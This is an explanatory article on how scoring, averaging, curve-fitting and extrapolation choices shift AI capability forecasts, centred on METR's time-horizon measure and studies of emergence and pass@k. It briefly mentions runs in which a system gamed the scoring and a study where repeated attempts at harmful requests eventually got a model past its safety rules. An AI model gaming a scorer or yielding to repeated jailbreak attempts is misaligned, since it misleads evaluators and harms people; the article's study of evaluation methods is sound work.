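# How averaging, scaling and curve-fitting choices change AI capability forecasts

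## How test results become a forecast date

A forecast of AI capability is an estimate of when AI systems will be able to do a stated kind of work, such as a software project that would take a skilled engineer a month. Many forecasts are based on test results. Researchers give AI systems a large set of tasks, condense each system's results into one number, plot the numbers against the systems' release dates, and extend the trend line until it reaches the stated capability. The date when the line reaches that capability is the arrival date.

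The forecast date depends on the test results and on what the analyst counts as a success, how they average the results, which systems they include and which curve they extend. Two competent analysts can start from the same results and reach dates a year or more apart.

### The basic terms

A task is one piece of work with instructions and a way of scoring the result, such as finding and fixing the bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks that many AI systems attempt. For example, RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. A run is one attempt by one AI system at one task. The same system may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat the attempt and compute a success rate, which is the share of runs that pass. A system that passes six of eight runs has a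 success rate of 75%.

Averages come in several kinds. Suppose three engineers finish the same task in 1, 2 and 32 hours. The mean (add the times, divide by three) is about 11.7 hours. The median, the middle value, is 2 hours. The geometric mean (multiply the times, take the cube root) is 4 hours. All three calculations are correct, but the mean is almost six times the median.

A logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so log₂(8) = 3 because 1 doubled three times is 8. The geometric mean is 2 raised to the ordinary mean of these logarithms. For the three engineers, the logarithms are 0, 1 and 5 and their mean is 2, so the geometric mean is 2² = 4 hours. Logarithms suit anything that grows by multiplication, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

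The logit does a similar job for probabilities. It is the logarithm (here the natural logarithm) of the odds of success, log(p/(1−p)). A success rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% (odds of four to one) has 1.39, and 99% has 4.60. On this scale the step from 98% to 99%, which halves the failures, is larger than the step from 50% to 60%.

### The time horizon in outline

The best-known measure for forecasts of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It expresses what a system can do in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks and 13 AI systems.

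First, people are timed as they attempt the tasks. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds, while others, such as rewriting a slow financial program to run on a graphics processor, take a working day or more. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite, 29% have no usable timings and rely on an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

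Next, the AI systems attempt the same tasks, several runs each, and a scoring program marks every run as pass or fail. For each system, the analyst then fits a curve that gives the probability of success at each human time. The curve slopes downward because longer tasks are harder. METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human time. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's 50% time horizon. Finally, the analyst plots each horizon against its system's release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used before this step, so the exponential growth in METR's chart is a finding rather than a product of the curve-fitting.

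A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long the system can work unattended. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a system with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

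### The choices, in the order an analyst meets them

1. The analyst sets the pass mark, the score at which a run counts as a success, and rules on runs in which the system gamed the scoring.
2. Several people's times on one task have to become a single human time, by one average or another, with or without the failed attempts.
3. Some curve has to link success to human time, and the data leave room for more than one shape.
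4. The required success rate (50%, 80%, 99%) picks the point on the curve at which the time horizon lies.
5. Weights determine how much each task, or each benchmark, contributes to a system's one number.
6. That number goes on a scale, which may be plain, logarithmic or logit, and a trend that is straight on one of them bends on another.
7. Only some AI systems and some years enter the trend.
8. The trend needs a shape, perhaps a straight line, perhaps a line with a breakpoint where the slope changes, perhaps a curve.
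9. If the forecast yields a spread of possible arrival dates, the analyst picks the mean, the median or the mode (the likeliest date) as the headline.

Most of these choices also arise when forecasters fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from a model's size, training data or computing power instead of its release date.

### From a horizon to a date

Suppose a system released today has a time horizon of h hours, and the horizon of the best systems doubles every D months. After t months the horizon is h · 2^(t/D). To find when it reaches a target H, set the two equal, divide by h and take logarithms to base 2:

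t = D · log₂(H/h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go, and D is the time each one takes.

METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes, or about 12 hours. The target here is one work-month of 167 hours, the milestone that Kwa and colleagues used. H/h is then 13.9 and log₂(13.9) is 3.8, so 3.8 doublings remain. At a doubling time of 4 months, they take about 15 months, which gives a forecast date of May 2027. At 7 months, they take about 27 months, which gives May 2028.

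METR's data support both doubling times. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of roughly 7 months for 2019 to 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023 on METR's later and larger suite.

If a different analysis multiplies the starting horizon by k, the wait changes by D · log₂(k) months. It gets shorter if k is above 1 and longer if k is below 1. Halving the horizon to 6 hours therefore adds one doubling, which is 4 or 7 months depending on D. Changing D changes the whole wait in proportion. The table applies the formula to a work-week (40 hours), a work-month (167 hours) and a work-year (2,000 hours), which are among the milestones in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software.

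| Target | Wait from 12 h, doubling every 4 months | Wait from 6 h, doubling every 4 months | Wait from 12 h, doubling every 7 months | Wait from 6 h, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 7 months | 11 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| 167 hours | 15 months | 19 months | 27 months | 34 months |
| 2,000 hours | 30 months | 34 months | 52 months | 59 months |

Halving the estimate of today's horizon delays the forecast date by the same number of months whether the target is a week or a year of work. The gap between the dates given by the two doubling times widens as the target gets more distant, from 5 months to 11 to 22. So for a distant target, an analyst can be badly wrong about how capable today's systems are and still get a usable date, provided the growth rate is right. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they wrote that their broad conclusion, that AI agents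 will do days or weeks of software work within a decade, would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten. An error that large is 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date by 23 months at their doubling time.

Opus 4.6 is no longer a frontier model. METR published a new capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work-week, and that the length of task models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would go from 40-hour tasks to tasks that take a work-month in about 7 months. Opus 4.6 is still the running example here because METR has published a full set of alternative estimates for it, which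 show how much each choice changes the result.

### Level, growth rate and extrapolation

The level (h in the formula) is how capable systems are at one date. The growth rate is how fast the level changes, expressed as the doubling time D. Extrapolation means assuming that the trend continues, in some particular shape, to a target that no system has yet reached.

An analysis choice can change the estimated time horizons a lot while barely changing their growth rate. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the running example, that shift would move the forecast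 date by about 5 months at the faster doubling time and 8 at the slower one, while a 10% change in the doubling time would move it by 2 or 3 months at most.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different set of tasks and a language model's estimates of how long they take humans. It puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at 37.7 hours, three times METR's figure, but finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's 4.3 months since 2023.

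This stability depends on the choice changing the horizons of old and new systems by the same factor. Suppose two systems are released 24 months apart, and the later one has a horizon 64 times as long. That is six doublings, or one every 4 months. If a new analysis halves both horizons, the ratio is still 64 and the doubling time stays at 4 months. If it halves only the later one, five doublings remain and the doubling time becomes 4.8 months. In the running example, halving only the later horizon makes the forecast start from 6 hours instead of 12 and grow more slowly, so the wait for a work-month goes from 15 months to 23. METR made an uneven correction of this kind in March 2026, when it fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by more than those of earlier ones. The fix lowered the recent ones by up to 20%.

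The data support extrapolation least. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the suite that produced the Opus 4.6 figure. Going from 12 hours to 16 takes 0.4 of a doubling. The suite can't reliably measure the other 3.4 doublings needed to reach a work-month (167 hours), so the forecast assumes that the trend holds. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the 2025 paper, wrote for METR that its most important numbers were the slope of the long-run trend and the date when a straight extrapolation reaches 167 hours, not the horizon of any particular model. The slope has held up well under reanalysis so far, but the date also depends on the trend continuing, which no reanalysis of old test runs can establish.

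### Sampling error and disagreement between analyses

Published horizons usually come with a confidence interval. METR computes its intervals with a bootstrap. A program randomly resamples the data thousands of times, drawing groups of similar tasks, then tasks within those groups, then runs of each task. It refits the success curve each time and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. This range reflects sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having used these particular tasks and runs instead of similar ones.

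Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. With a 4-month doubling time, the formula puts a work-month 20 months away if the low end is right and 5 months away if the high end is. The interval is this wide because the suite had too few hard tasks to show the limit of the model's ability. Only 19 tasks had estimated human times above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time.

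Wide as it is, the interval describes one analysis, repeated on reshuffled data. Every refit uses the same pass mark, the same human times and the same type of curve, so the interval cannot show what a colleague with different and equally defensible habits would have found. METR's March 2026 note tried to find out. Reasonable alternative curves changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public, which an analyst might do for fear that a model had trained on them, cut it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes and would push the work-month back by 3 to 5 months. (METR suspects that a handful of tasks on which the model did unusually well explain this drop, so the border with sampling error is not a sharp one.)

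Most of these alternatives gave estimates inside the confidence interval, and METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. This is somewhat reassuring, though it would be hard for an estimate to fall outside an interval this wide. Most of the alternatives also lowered the estimate. This matters because a modelling choice can keep shifting estimates in one direction however many tasks researchers add, while sampling error can go in either direction and shrinks with more tasks.

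An analyst can account for some choices in the interval. When ErnestScribbler treated the human times as uncertain instead of exact, the intervals widened by 14%. But an interval may leave out other sources of uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* calculates the intervals around its projected dates by resampling the AI models 10,000 times. It states that these intervals leave out the uncertainty from METR's sample of tasks, which amounted to 15 months for Opus 4.6 alone.

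## What counts as success on a single attempt

An analyst has to mark each run as a success or a failure before averaging results or fitting a curve. This is easy when the answer is a single number, but results often come in degrees. For example, a program may run somewhat faster than before, a report may earn six points out of nine, or 17 of 20 steps may be right. A pass mark sorts these results into successes and failures, and all runs on the same side of it count the same.

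Suppose an examiner grades each run out of ten, and each system's grades follow a bell curve around its average with a standard deviation of one point. Five successive systems average 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. With a pass mark of 7, their success rates are 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%, which looks like little progress followed by a breakthrough. Lowering the pass mark to 5 changes the rates for the same grades to 16%, 50%, 84%, 98% and 99.9%, which looks like fast early progress that then levels off.

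### When every step must be right

Exact-match scoring puts the pass mark at the very top: one wrong step fails the whole run. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. For a task of 20 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Steps right on average | Runs with all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
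| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

On a 20-step problem scored by exact match, raising per-step accuracy from 70% to 80% adds two correct steps on average but lifts the score from about 0% to about 1%. Raising it from 90% to 99% adds fewer than two correct steps but lifts the score by 70 percentage points.

*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), which applies this formula to AI agents that write software, calls it an upper bound because real errors are often correlated and can cascade. But correlation can also raise the success rate above the formula's result. If a system's errors are concentrated in a few runs, more of its runs have no errors. In the extreme case, where each run is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 95% accuracy per step means that 95% of runs succeed, rather than the 36% the formula gives. Agents that notice and fix their own mistakes also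 do better than the formula predicts.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concluded that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities, which would undermine any forecast that extends a trend line.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. They consider a model that writes its answer one token (a digit or a fragment of a word) at a time and whose error per token falls smoothly with size. With N parameters, it gets a token right with probability p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is positive and α negative. On an answer of L tokens, exact match gives a score of about p^L, which stays near zero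 and then rises sharply as N grows. Counting the wrong tokens gives about L(1 − p), which falls gradually.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested how scoring affects apparent jumps in ability, using four GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, which counts only fully correct answers, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. Scoring the same outputs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, made the improvement smooth. With more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored slightly above chance, at rates too low for a short test to detect.

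The second test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that awards 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Rescoring Google's LaMDA models by the probability they placed on the correct option made the jumps in performance disappear. A third test created a jump on purpose. Small image-compression networks reproduced pictures with steadily less error as they grew, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

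Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that emergent abilities are impossible. Critics have objected on two grounds.

The strict score is often what people care about, since an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that it is unclear whether anyone can predict the strict score from the gradual one, and that researchers may recognise the right gradual score only after they have seen the jump. This is a serious problem for forecasting. In the arithmetic example, the analyst can calculate the strict score by raising p, the chance of getting each digit right, to the power of the number of digits, but nobody has such a formula for a month-long software project.

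The other objection is that some jumps remain when the score changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, throughout training. Performance rose sharply only once the training loss had fallen below a certain point, whether the measure was accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the squared error of the model's probabilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared copies of a model that differed only in their random seeds. On addition problems, the copies fell into separate clusters even under a continuous score, the loss on the worst single token. That score is still harsh, but it has no cutoff that could have created the clusters.

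*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which of them reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. Much of the evidence for real jumps comes from small models or from following a single model through training. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous shifts in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Forecasts instead compare finished models released months apart, and it is hard to say how often such jumps would appear in those trends.

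A forecaster who sees a jump can check it by replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible and by looking at easy and hard tasks separately, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends. Separating the tasks helps because pooling them can also create an apparent jump.

### Moving the pass mark on workplace tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually direct test of how the pass mark affects results, because it applies three pass marks to the same grades. People with at least six months' experience in an occupation graded AI answers to text-based tasks like those in their occupation. The study covered 12,078 tasks and 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each worker graded five answers to one task, without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person.

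The grades ran from 1 to 9 and reflected how a manager would probably see the work. Grades of 1 to 3 meant the answer needed substantial or complete rework, and grades of 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing. An answer graded 7 was just good enough to use as delivered, one graded 8 was as good as an average worker's, and one graded 9 was better.

The title contrasts two ways automation could arrive. If the success curve is steep, a better model suddenly masters tasks of a length that earlier models nearly always failed (a crashing wave). If the curve is flat, a better model succeeds slightly more often on tasks of every length (a rising tide). The researchers found a flat curve. At a pass mark of 7, the success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long.

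| Pass mark | Success rate, all models | Task length at 50% success | Doubling time of task length | Time for failure rate to halve | Forecast success rate in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (sufficient) | 60.0% | about 100 hours | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years | 88–97% |
| 8 (average worker) | 49.7% | about 2.6 hours | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years | 85–96% |
| 9 (superior) | 27.0% | 0.2 seconds | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years | 78–91% |

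The task lengths in the third column follow from the published success curves. For example, at a pass mark of 7, the log-odds of success are 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(minutes), and they reach zero, or 50% success, at about 6,000 minutes. The last three columns cover only frontier models, and their ranges span tasks of different lengths.

Raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 lowers the success rate by ten percentage points and cuts the 50% time horizon by a factor of almost 40. At 9 the horizon is a fifth of a second, which is meaningless as a length of work and shows only that the fitted curve is below 50% for every task in the survey. These swings are large because success barely depends on task length, so a small drop in the curve greatly changes the length at which it crosses 50%. Mertens and colleagues also fitted their formula to Kwa and colleagues' software tasks and found a slope four times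 as steep. With that slope, the drop in log-odds between pass marks of 7 and 8 would shorten the horizon by a factor of about 2.6.

Requiring average-worker quality instead of bare sufficiency should delay the forecast date by about a year, which is much less than a factor of 40 suggests. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings, which take a little over a year at 2.4 to 2.7 months each. The success rates imply nearly the same delay, since the stricter pass mark lowers them by 0.42 in log-odds and frontier models gained 0.41 a year.

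Growth rates are harder to read. Mertens and colleagues describe progress as even faster at the higher pass marks, and the doubling times do get shorter. But the time for the failure rate to halve gets longer, which looks like slower progress. Both figures depend on more than the pace of improvement. With a constant slope, the doubling time in years is

0.301 × slope ÷ yearly gain in log-odds

where 0.301 is log₁₀(2) and the slope is the log-odds lost when a task gets ten times as long. For frontier models at a pass mark of 7, this is 0.301 × 0.308 ÷ 0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months. A flatter curve shortens the doubling time even if the models improve no faster, and the curve is flatter at 9. The researchers point out that an almost flat curve could shift up by a hair, with virtually no extra automation, and still produce an extremely short doubling time. They therefore prefer to track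 success rates.

Failure rates have the opposite problem, because for a given yearly gain in log-odds they halve more slowly when the success rate is low, as it is at a pass mark of 9. Log-odds avoid both distortions. Models released in 2025 were ahead of older ones by about 0.36 log-odds at pass marks of 7 and 8 and by 0.41 at 9, so the pace was similar at all three marks and perhaps slightly faster at the strictest.

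By 2030 the forecasts for 7 and 9 are 6 to 10 points apart, compared with 33 points in the survey data. This narrowing depends on assuming that log-odds keep rising at a constant rate, which brings all success rates closer together as they approach 100%. Mertens and colleagues consider their forecasts an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. The tasks were also tidier than most jobs, because each came with all the information it required and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer.

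Software has a similar gap between passing tests and being good enough. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes a METR follow-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, the success curve could never rise above 50%, and the system would have no 50% time horizon.

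### One success in k runs, or k successes in a row

An evaluator who has several runs of each task can also ask for more than one success, or for just one success in several tries. The share of tasks that a system solves in at least one of k runs is known as pass@k, and the share that it solves in all k runs as pass^k. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard estimates for a task with n runs, of which c passed:

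at least one of k: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

all k: C(c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If a system passed six of eight runs and k is 4, there are 70 ways to choose the four runs. Only two runs failed, so every choice includes at least one pass, and the first estimate is 100%. In 15 of the 70 choices, all four runs are passes, so the second estimate is 21%.

Which measure suits a forecast depends on what happens to failed attempts. If a proof checker or a good set of tests can pick out the correct answer, one success in k runs is enough. But a company that lets an agent process refunds unattended needs it to succeed every time. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports a substantial gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time for all the models it covers. Many published evaluations give only the success rate of a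 single run, so readers can't tell how large the gap is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) identifies this reliance on single runs as a problem.

The single-run success rate can't stand in for how often a system passes all of several runs, or at least one of them. If a system has a 50% chance of passing each task on every run, it will pass all four of four runs on 6% of tasks and at least one on 94%. If it instead always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its single-run rate is still 50%, but both four-run rates are also 50%. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, use this difference as a diagnostic. If a system passes all k runs more often than its single-run rate raised to the power k predicts, some shared factor, such as the difficulty of the task, affects the runs.

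Nguyen and Fithian, cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), found that all of a system's runs on a task in METR's data had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao also reports a reanalysis that Merlet Echavarría published in October 2026, which counts a task as solved only if four runs all pass. This stricter criterion shortens the 50% time horizon by a factor of 2.33 on METR's original suite and 2.39 on the later one (geometric means across models).

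That is a modest reduction for such a strict rule. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, a 50% chance of four straight passes would require a single-run success rate of 84%, and for most of the models in Zhao's analysis the horizon would shrink at least fivefold. It shrinks less because so many tasks are ones that a system either always passes or always fails. (Repeated runs also bear on how failures build up within a task, which matters for the required success rate.)

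In the running example, a factor of 2.39 would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 5, so reaching a horizon of one work-month would take 1.3 more doublings. That would take 20 months instead of 15 at the faster doubling time, or 35 instead of 27 at the slower one. It is unclear whether the growth rate would change too, because an average over models doesn't show whether old and new ones differ.

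### How averaging produces a power law

Differences in difficulty between tasks also change how quickly the failure rate falls as the number of attempts, k, grows. If a system solves a given task with probability p on each independent run, the chance that all k runs fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, by the same factor with every extra run. But when researchers gave models many tries at a set of mathematics problems, the average failure rate fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law (a constant times k^(−b)), so that each doubling of k cut it by the same factor.

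Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that both descriptions are correct. In the simplest case, the tasks' values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k runs is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

The average failure rate across the set is 10% after 9 runs and 1% after 99. A single task with p = 0.5 would have a failure rate of 0.2% after 9 runs and practically zero after 99. Each task's failure rate falls exponentially with the number of runs, but the average falls close to a power law with b = 1, because the easy tasks are solved quickly and leave a shrinking group of very hard ones.

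The general case takes two more lines. Only tasks with small p still matter when k is large, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose the density of tasks near p = 0 is C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. Substituting u = kp gives

∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a number that doesn't depend on k. The exponent b therefore describes how many nearly impossible tasks the benchmark contains. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies this pattern of hard tasks.

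Failure rates on individual items fell exponentially, as the theory predicted, in tests on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that other researchers had used to try to get models to break their safety rules. The theory also explains why one model, Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, had shown no power law on the harmful requests. Every request eventually worked on it, so no group of nearly impossible items slowed the fall in the average failure rate.

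To extrapolate, Schaeffer and colleagues first estimated the spread of p across tasks and then calculated the average from it, instead of fitting a line to the average. On simulated data, this cut the relative error in b by about a factor of ten. A fitted power law also cannot hold forever on a finite benchmark. If the system can solve every task, the hardest one eventually accounts for most of the remaining failures, and the average failure rate starts to fall exponentially, faster than the power law predicts. If some tasks are impossible for it, the failure rate levels off at those tasks' share of the benchmark.

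## Averaging human completion times

The pass mark determines which runs count as successes. To turn successes into a time horizon, the analyst also needs a length for every task. These lengths are based on how long people take to complete the tasks, and different people's times on the same task can vary several-fold.

### Where a task's length comes from

METR hires contractors to make timed attempts at each task and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than the others. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and the successful ones determine its length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a later version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, reports that 21 of the 169 tasks in the first suite (12%) had only an estimated length. In the 228-task suite, the share is 29%. Long tasks have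 estimated lengths more often than short ones, as Cotra notes, so the estimates matter most for the newest systems. The RE-Bench problems count as eight hours each because participants had eight hours to get the best score they could.

A task's measured length also depends on who does it. METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate the time a professional would need at work, because contractors start without the background that an employee has. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintain it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

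### Three averages of the same times

Suppose three contractors finish a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours. The median is 2 hours, the geometric mean 2.5 and the arithmetic mean (the ordinary mean) 3.7. If the slowest had taken 16 hours, the median would still be 2, but the geometric mean would be 3.2 and the arithmetic mean 6.3. If instead the fastest had guessed the answer in six minutes, the geometric mean would fall from 2.5 hours to 1.2, but the arithmetic mean only from 3.7 to 3.4.

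A manager budgeting time for a hundred tasks needs the arithmetic mean, because a hundred times the mean is the total number of hours. The median and the geometric mean are better guides to how long a typical person takes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts AI success better than the arithmetic mean does. They attribute this to the times being roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the times roughly follow a bell curve.

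For lognormal times, the gap between the two means depends only on the spread. Let x be the natural logarithm of a time t, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The geometric mean is e^μ, which is also the median. The arithmetic mean is the average of e^x over the bell curve:

E[t] = ∫ e^x · e^(−(x−μ)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) dx

Completing the square in the exponent gives

x − (x−μ)²/(2σ²) = μ + σ²/2 − (x − μ − σ²)²/(2σ²)

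The last term describes another bell curve, which integrates to 1, so E[t] = e^(μ + σ²/2). Dividing by e^μ gives the ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean:

exp(σ²/2)

Alexander Barry, in a March 2026 note for METR, estimated σ at 0.78 for METR's contractors. The ratio is then 1.36.

In practice the gap is smaller. Thomas Kwa says in a January note (METR, 2026) that using the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%. The gap is probably smaller mostly because each task has few timings, and a handful of people often won't include one of the very slow ones. With n timings, the expected arithmetic mean exceeds the expected geometric mean by a factor of exp((σ²/2)(1 − 1/n)), which is 1.26 for four timings.

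The formula also assumes that extremely slow people are as rare as a bell curve implies. Korenblit, a data-science student, reanalysed METR's public data and found more extreme times than that. A Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted the logarithms of the times better than a bell curve. If the logarithms followed that distribution exactly, the times would have no finite arithmetic mean, because enormous values would not be rare enough to keep it finite. Real times are limited because people give up, but the arithmetic mean of four timings could still depend heavily on whether one was very slow.

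### When the average changes the growth rate

If switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean lengthens every task by 36%, every system's horizon also lengthens by 36% and the doubling time stays the same. In the running example, which has a 4-month doubling time, the forecast date still moves about two months earlier because the target is now easier, since a task with an arithmetic mean of 167 hours has a geometric mean of only about 123 hours.

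The switch changes the growth rate if the spread of completion times differs between short and long tasks. With σ at 0.5 for short tasks and 1.0 for long ones, it would multiply short lengths by 1.13 and long ones by 1.65. This would add 0.54 of a doubling to the gap between an earlier system with a short horizon and a later one with a long horizon. If that gap was six doublings over 24 months before the switch, the doubling time would fall from 4 months to 3.7. Barry found no clear sign that the spread varies with length. The number of timings could also matter, since a task with only one successful timing has the same length under every average.

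Errors in task lengths can be much more uneven than this. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench's software problems. Annotators had sorted these problems into ranges of estimated completion time. The shortest range, "under 15 minutes", had a midpoint of 3.9 minutes (again a geometric mean). Contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks in this range, for a geometric mean of 33. They took between two and three hours on two tasks in the range of one to four hours, close to its two-hour midpoint.

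The annotators seem to have underestimated human times about eightfold on the easy tasks and hardly at all on the harder ones. That would lower the horizons of weak models, which pass mainly easy tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.83 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks, while the more capable o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Between the two models, the horizon grew 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified and 6-fold on METR's tasks. The fitted doubling times were about 70 and 143 days. Six timed tasks are weak evidence, and the benchmarks differ in other ways, but an uneven error in human times may have made growth on SWE-bench Verified look twice as fast.

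This affects METR's long-run trend less than a trend through recent systems only. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the lengths of the longest tasks were wrong by a factor of 2.3 relative to the shortest, the error would be 1.2 doublings, or 9% of that range. A rise in horizon from 10 minutes to 12 hours is only about six doublings, so the same error would be almost 20% of it. According to METR's January note, Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, warned that most of the longer tasks have no timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025.

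### Noise in the lengths

Even without a systematic error, individual task lengths are imprecise. For his March note, Barry compared the timings of contractors who had succeeded at the same task, and compared estimates with timings that METR collected later. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, as far as the data can show, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. Taking the geometric mean of four successful timings halves the standard deviation on the log scale to 0.39, and 80% of these means should be within a factor of 1.65 of the true length.

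The estimates may be less accurate than Barry's note suggests. The spread in the note (σ = 1.05) implies that 70% of them are within a factor of 3, but in a comment on another reanalysis, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% were. Korenblit refitted a model of the trend with the wider error and found little change.

Random errors don't cancel out at the long end of the suite. Suppose 40 tasks truly take 4 hours and 4 tasks truly take 16, and one label in ten is four times too high. Then four of the 4-hour tasks are labeled 16 hours, and about half the tasks labeled 16 hours are really 4-hour tasks. A system that always passes 4-hour tasks and never passes 16-hour ones would seem to have a 50% horizon of about 16 hours.

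At a required success rate of 80%, the error comes mostly from task lengths that are too low. A 10-hour task labeled as 2 hours adds failures among tasks that the system would otherwise pass, and a few such failures are enough to bring the success rate below 80%. Noise in the labels therefore tends to lower 80% horizons for all systems, while it raises 50% horizons mainly for the most capable ones.

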